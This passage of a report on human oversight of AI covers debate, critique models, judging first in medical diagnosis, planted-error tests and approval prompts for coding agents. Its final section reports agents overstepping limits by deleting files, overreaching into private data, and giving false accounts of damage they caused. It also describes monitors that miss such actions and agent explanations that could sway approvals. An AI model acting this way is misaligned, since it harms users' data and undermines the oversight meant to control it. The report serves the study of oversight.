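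However, a single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to do better than simply deferring to a model that is usually right. The COVID-19 figures suggest that this would be hard. If people treated a more accurate adviser in the same way, they would make more correct decisions with the adviser than with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time, people would be correct in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for debate and 80% if they always deferred to the adviser.

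Debate would still catch more errors. People accepted 63% of the single adviser's wrong answers, while debate judges chose the wrong answer 30% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful where an undetected error would be serious or the AI's reliability is unknown. It also takes time, as the COVID-19 sessions averaged 11 minutes per claim, with one adviser or two, while the Los Angeles court staff have about four minutes for a whole file.

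Overseers can save time by keeping only the judgments people feel sure about and sending the rest to someone else. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. In the 2026 experiments, keeping only answers with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75% but left just 28% of them.

Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but it multiplies the human time needed and can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

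Truth may also have less of an advantage than the 2024 results suggested. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. This gives some support to debate, where an opponent can correct a false argument immediately.

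In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found that a side's style of argument also moved judges' verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

### When a settled question looks open

False balance means presenting two sides as equally strong when the evidence clearly favours one. Two-sided explanations can easily create it, because giving both sides equal space suggests that they are equally well supported. People who would have accepted a correct answer may then start to doubt it, as some fact-checkers did after reading ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

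The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough measure of this risk. Among people who started with a right answer and at least 70% confidence, 13% had switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after hearing from a single adviser. Among those equally confident in a wrong answer, 33% had switched to the right one after a debate. No group answered twice without help, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

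At these rates, debate can do harm when most people are already right. If 90 of 100 people were confident in the right answer, a debate would lead about 12 of them to abandon it and correct about 3 of the other 10. If only half were right at the start, it would correct about 17 people and mislead about 7. Debating every question is therefore a poor idea, even if debate helps on the difficult ones.

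How the counterevidence is written matters too. The following illustration uses an invented debt case of the kind that court staff review. A one-sided recommendation might read:

> Grant judgment for $4,210. The account statements show this balance, and the last payment falls within the time limit for suing.

A two-sided version might read:

> Does the file support judgment for $4,210?
>
> For: The account statements show this balance (page 12). The last payment falls within the time limit for suing (page 9).
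>
> Against: The list of debts sold to the plaintiff gives a different account number (page 31).
>
> Deciding question: Does any page show that the plaintiff bought this account?

Everything in the one-sided version is true, but it leaves out the fact that could defeat the claim. The two-sided version lists the page for each fact and what would resolve the conflict, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge which side is better written. It also omits the recommendation, as Miller's design allows. A court that wanted one could add "Do not grant judgment unless the plaintiff can show that it owns this account".

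A poor two-sided version would include a line like "Against: Some judges take a stricter view of debt claims." Like a standing caveat, that line would fit every file, so the reviewer learns nothing about this one from it. If the AI finds no real problem, it would be more honest to write "No contrary evidence found in the 55 pages searched". The reviewer can then see that the evidence is lopsided, though not whether the AI missed something.

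### A second model that looks for faults

Critiques avoid some of this false balance because a critic can report that it found nothing. They can also help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the story was set in a video game, which a reader could confirm from the story's mention of Minecraft. People found about 50% more flaws in such summaries when they had a model's critiques.

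*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to computer code. Its critic, a version of GPT-4 trained at OpenAI, caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its critique removed some of these false reports, but their reviews still contained more of them than reviews written without AI. Developers can set the length of the critiques, and longer ones caught more real bugs but included more false or trivial ones.

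A critique can also narrow a reviewer's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs containing planted faults, with or without a review from ChatGPT. When given a review, they kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the code it mentioned. They reported more minor faults than developers working alone, but did not report a greater number of serious faults. Similarly, the British mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

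The reviews saved no time either, even when the researchers supplied one that identified every planted fault, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) suggests how much checking this can involve. On 240 proposed code changes, ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. Some of its other suggestions may have been sound, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

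Current models invent fewer faults, though asking them for more detail can make them invent more. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers without human involvement. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way, so the extra requirements mostly made them stricter. Some of the programs labelled correct had real defects. On a more reliable set, the false rejection rate was 3.7% with only a verdict and 5.9% with an explanation and fix.

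When faults are rare, even these lower rates create the same problem as false hospital alerts. If 10 of 1,000 programs were faulty, a critic that rejected 5.9% of the sound ones would raise about 58 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to dismiss, a reviewer would spend nearly ten hours on them.

### What neither side knows

A counterargument helps only if the model that writes it can recognize the problem. In all three debate experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model. Two copies that have learned the same outdated drug dose may argue at length about other matters and never mention the error. A model's critique may also leave out flaws that the model can recognize, and Saunders and colleagues found signs of this even in large models.

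Adding more AI agents may not fill such gaps. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) warns doctors not to treat repeated agreement between AI agents as a second opinion. A later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the source material and contributes something new, such as a missing test or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

AI judges may correct each other more often when a panel combines different models. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges that discussed debates among themselves. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the rates were 19% and 26%. Different models may still share mistakes if they learned from the same sources.

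People who read the same critique can stop judging independently of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little to establish an effect, but an editor who saw only the closer ratings might think reviewers disagreed less about the paper than they did. The AI found no problems when it checked its own critique, but it flagged several in critiques written by people.

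The debate experiments can't show how serious shared blind spots are, because the researchers always gave one debater the right answer, which nobody can guarantee outside an experiment. If a doctor asks two copies of a model to argue for two diagnoses and the patient has a third disease, the better argument will still lead to the wrong treatment. Miller's design lets the doctor ask about a third diagnosis, but the doctor or the system has to think of it first.

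## Doctors asked to judge before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis is more likely to notice when two opposing arguments both leave it out. Cognitive forcing is any design meant to make people think for themselves before they can see or accept the AI's answer. Overseers may have to wait for the advice, press a button to ask for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to revise it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's snap judgment.

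### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the table pools them.

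| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch more errors but did not improve their overall score. The averages imply that they accepted right advice about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On those rough figures, people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more reluctant to accept any advice (the threshold moved from about −0.5 to −0.2). Even with forcing, they did much worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong.

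The forcing designs lowered user ratings, but by less than later accounts of the experiment might suggest. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. Across all the designs with AI, the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong.

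Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mainly helps people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest. A gap appeared only when the substitute also had to be right, with the high group rising from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%.

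### An AI that got steadily worse

The AI's error rate never changed in the meal experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down, and whether judging before they saw its answer would help them notice.

Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

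Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because every suggestion in the last block was wrong, 58% is also the share of wrong suggestions that participants overrode. Individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than the judge-first group did before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy stayed steady, so fatigue or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

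Judging first did not help. Over the whole experiment the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.72), but in the last block those who judged first got 52% right and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only 24 people, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse to 2 points better for judging first. The gap changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), which is some evidence that judging first did relatively worse as the AI failed. The experiment provides stronger evidence against a large benefit from judging first than for harm.

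Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, six people (12.5%, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 25%), three from each group, mentioned it unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 52%) said it had become less reliable. No group used an AI that stayed reliable, so some of these participants might have said the same about a system that had not changed.

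### Why doctors gave up right answers

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the judge-first group, participants became less confident in their unaided answers from block to block, although their accuracy did not fall. The researchers think the advertised 96% led participants to overestimate the AI and to see each disagreement as their own mistake.

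The paper also reports that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, but the evidence for this is thin. On five-point scales, average confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. The declines differed in when they became statistically significant, but trust varied much more between people, so a fall of the same size was harder to detect.

A little arithmetic shows why self-doubt would be reasonable at first and a mistake later. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI's. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

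chance of disagreement = h × (1 − r) + (1 − h) × r

Here h is the doctor's accuracy and r is the AI's. An AI that was 96% accurate would disagree with this doctor on about 22% of recordings and be right in six out of seven of those disagreements, so a doctor who believed the 96% figure would be sensible to defer every time. But the number of disagreements should have raised suspicion.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
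|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

The early change is hard to see in ten recordings. By the last block it should have been obvious, since with an AI as good as advertised, eight or more disagreements in ten would occur only about one time in 5,000. But to notice this, doctors had to count the disagreements themselves, because the screen didn't show a tally. Judging first made each disagreement explicit, but participants still had to treat it as evidence about the AI as well as about the heart sound.

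Telling doctors the patients' outcomes may not be enough to show them that an AI's labels are unreliable either. In the first drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, participants saw all 60 patient outcomes and still rated the reliability of the AI's mistaken labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint.

### When judging first helps

Judging first looks better when compared with having no AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customized to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Part of that gain could come from a second look at the case. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%, but chance could explain the difference between 82% and 85%. On the final diagnosis and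 next steps, though, they scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The AI alone scored close to 90%, so a design that weakened its influence was likely to lower physicians' scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order is better for catching them. In the judge-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

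Judging first also changed the AI's advice. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's answers shifted towards theirs despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of judge-first cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen an answer, its list contained all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would partly be seeing their own opinion repeated. Developers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

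Results outside these trials are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when shown before the reviews, and often had no effect on people who had already read the reviews. Reading the reviews first can therefore protect people from a misleading summary, but it can also keep them from benefiting from an accurate one.

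People's skill without the AI matters because a first answer helps only if it is often right. In the meal experiment, unaided people picked the right ingredient on about half of the questions that the AI got wrong, so forcing could prevent some errors. But the heart-sound participants also had useful skill, and many abandoned right answers. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, since they could replay the recordings. Lost confidence is a better explanation, although nobody has tested it directly. An experiment could test it by telling half the doctors that the AI is 96% accurate and telling the others nothing, or by showing some of them how often they had been right.

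People also don't always stick to the first view they state, and some analysts in Anthropic's trial abandoned theirs. Judging first is most likely to help when overseers have good reason to trust their own answer and know that they do.

Time is a bigger obstacle in daily work. Six Danish eye doctors interviewed for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) saw the value of an assessment free of outside influence, but said the extra time per image would cancel out the AI's efficiency gains. They felt that writing down their reasons repeated what they already put in the patient's record. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions.

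Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking method uses a person's first judgment without asking them to revise it. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with ordinary AI advice, it raised accuracy by 8 points for the least skilled third of people and by about 2 points for the most skilled third. It did badly where people were barely better than guessing, as with fake hotel reviews.

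If all three judgments are independent and both people are equally accurate, the method's accuracy is:

h × r + h² × (1 − r) + h × r × (1 − h)

For doctors who are right 80% of the time, this method gives an accuracy of 93% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, 80% with one that is right half the time, and 64% with one that is always wrong. It would have worked well in the middle of the heart-sound experiment, but not at the end, when the best response was to switch the AI off.

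Recorded first answers could help a hospital decide when to do that. A program that counts disagreements across hundreds of cases would detect a rise from a quarter of cases to a half, which every individual doctor might miss. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system. Doctors would not need to interpret the disagreements correctly, though a rise could also mean that the doctors or the patients had changed.

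In a 2026 commentary, described in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that to oversee an AI, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording and reject any answer, but they lacked accurate knowledge of how well the system was working.

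### Planting known errors

In response to the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) proposes in *A human in the loop is not a control* that organizations plant known errors among the items people review, count how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

Airports have done something similar for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that inserts images of guns and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. Real weapons are so rare that screeners get little practice and almost no feedback, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. The planted images make threats more common, tell screeners at once whether they have spotted one, and leave a record of their performance. Under European rules, screeners who score too low must retrain, as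 Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Screeners' scores on planted images reflect real performance to some extent. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores overstate how many real threats they would find.

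Judging an individual takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. The effect of using k times as many images follows a standard formula:

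new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Using four times as many images would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to 0.9. The number needed also depends on how hard the images are to catch. By the last half-year, screeners were catching so many planted images that reaching 0.7 took 189 images, up from 93 at the start. They may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images.

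The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At a similar rate, someone who approves 50 AI outputs a day would see about 1.5 planted errors daily and need roughly three months of working days to reach 100. Ten reviewers together would reach 100 in about seven days. If they caught 80 of them, the margin of error on their catch rate would be about 8 percentage points either way. An organization could therefore find out quickly how well its review process works, but would need months of data before judging any one reviewer.

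Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Similarly, planting an absurd drug dose would show whether a doctor was paying attention, but not whether the doctor could spot a plausible wrong diagnosis.

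A catch rate alone can't measure how well a reviewer tells right from wrong answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Buser and colleagues could not get a usable count of false alarms from the airport's system. Some other systems also insert complete images of harmless bags, which makes false alarms measurable. A hospital could do the same by mixing in advice it knows to be right and counting how often doctors reject it.

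A wrong diagnosis planted to test doctors could lead to treatment if a doctor accepts it, whereas a fictional gun that an airport screener misses harms nobody. The system would have to withdraw the diagnosis before anyone acted on it, or the hospital would have to run the test on past cases. Doctors who know that a case is old may check it more or less carefully than they would with a patient waiting.

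## Software users approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run programs on the user's own computer. Before some of these steps, the agent may stop and show a permission prompt, where the user approves or rejects the action. A user who wrongly lets an agent delete a folder may never get it back, whereas a hospital could withdraw a planted diagnosis before anyone acted on it.

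### What a permission prompt shows

Most approval prompts show a command, the line of text that tells the computer what to run. But the user needs to know what the command will change, whether they can undo the change, and whether the command belongs to the task they set.

The text of a command can be a poor guide to what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that kind of edit. The script was harmless, but few people could have confirmed this at a glance. A short command can hide more. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains, so a user who hasn't read that file doesn't know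 what they are approving.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

They judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on files. These counts add up to more than 105 because some reports involved both problems. User review contributed far less often than mistakes by the model (168 reports) or weak safeguards in the surrounding software (218).

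In 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover the files, some or all of the data was permanently lost. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

We can't tell from public reports how often prompts fail, because people write about a wiped drive but seldom about a prompt that let them prevent one. We also can't assume that a prompt would have saved the 80 users who had switched prompts off. Zhong and colleagues explain that such users are avoiding hundreds of prompts per session. Someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times may well do so again, a problem known as approval fatigue, which is the counterpart of alert fatigue in hospitals.

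### How many prompts users approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

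Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. As with override rates in hospitals, the approval rate alone doesn't show that, because most prompts concern safe commands that a careful user would also approve. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this gap doesn't measure inattention either.

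An experiment with planted errors provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

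Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a language model check the agent's actions and block the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. Without that figure, we can't calculate their discrimination or tell whether the decline during a session came from worse discrimination or a more lenient threshold. If they approved 97% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, the formulas from the worked example give a d′ of about 0.8 and a threshold of about −1.5, which is more lenient than the −1.1 of the analysts who followed their agent's choice of method.

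The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might catch more. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start. Even so, 13.6% is so low that it's hard to regard routine approval as a strong safeguard.

Anthropic says it made auto mode the default mainly because it lets Claude work longer without interruption and was at least as safe as manual review in the company's tests. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer.

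Automatic checks also miss unwanted actions. In the earlier engineering tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

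The model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision. Adding back the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions made the model worse at catching overeager behaviour. The test added both at once, so the explanations may not be the cause. But a person who reads an agent's reasons just before clicking "approve" could also be talked into a bad decision.

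In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users can judge better than any model whether an action is what they meant, provided the approval prompt describes what the agent is about to do.

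### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving AI agents' actions and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

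Practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. While 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 67.3% were less willing to approve an action that didn't fit the task. These rules are sensible, but they only work if the user can tell from the prompt that an action is a deletion or falls outside the task.

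Of the respondents, 57.9% wanted lasting records of the agent's activity, but 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip its reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that "more transparency does not always make oversight easier". They recommend that tools highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used, and that prompts state whether the user can undo an action.

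They also warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A system that learns from past clicks may pick up only the effects of tiredness or a deadline. Rejections can be ambiguous too. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to that one step, or to any approach that needs the password.

These answers are all self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers, a different group, caught only 13.6% of the planted commands.

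Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code.

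Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Awareness may not be the cause, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. Still, the finding suggests that awareness alone is not enough to ensure close review.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could instead decide once, before they tire, what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

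One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
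|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved when a prompt asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

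Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most decisions came back to users as prompts, and users approved them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

People who had ruled out an action in advance never saw a prompt about it, which would raise the approval rate among those who saw one. But this can't explain the whole result, because counting every participant and every rule, 60.4% of overreaching actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40.3% in the first. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but the first 94 eligible participants showed a similar difference.

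Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because "overreach" here means any action outside the task, even one the user wanted. Everyone in the third group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and so did 88% of those who approved every action. People may reasonably accept useful offers they never asked for. It is harder to explain why 17 of the 23 people who had chosen "ask" for private information then let the assistant read their private messages, when only 12 of 34 did so in the first group.

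The first group's results also show that people can answer prompts quite selectively. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a threshold of about −0.7. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. But the session was short, with 18 prompts, and the tasks were familiar, so we can't attribute all of the selectivity to the wording.

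### Prompts that state consequences

Even a plain description of an agent's next step can leave out what makes it harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the approval request that the file contains the invoices they wanted to keep private.

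The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. It did not say whether the action broke the user's instructions.

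Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that violated the instructions. The last two rows of the table use the formulas from the worked example, where approving a safe action counts as accepting right advice.

| | Short description | Exact details | Instructions and full log | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved safe actions | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Approved unsafe actions | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
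| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |

With more information, people became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones and less inclined to approve either. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Twenty people per prompt were too few to show that the consequence statement was better than the log, though the statement did make decisions about five seconds faster.

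Prompts that state an action's consequence would be less useful if unsafe requests were rare. Compared with the short description, stating the consequence prevented 31 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests and caused 6 extra rejections per 100 safe ones. At these rates, it increases the number of correct decisions only if more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, the change would be justified only if approving an unsafe action were at least about 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Leaking a customer database is easily that bad, but creating a badly named file is not. The extra 17 seconds per decision would also add about 28 minutes a day for someone with 100 prompts, and the time and effort needed to check affect whether people check at all.

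The consequence statement also has to be correct. The volunteers saw only accurate statements, but the monitoring program meant to produce them detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A user who learns to trust the statement might overlook the violations the program misses. Hossain and colleagues recognize this danger and propose testing people with wrong or incomplete statements. The statement also didn't help people catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the statement.

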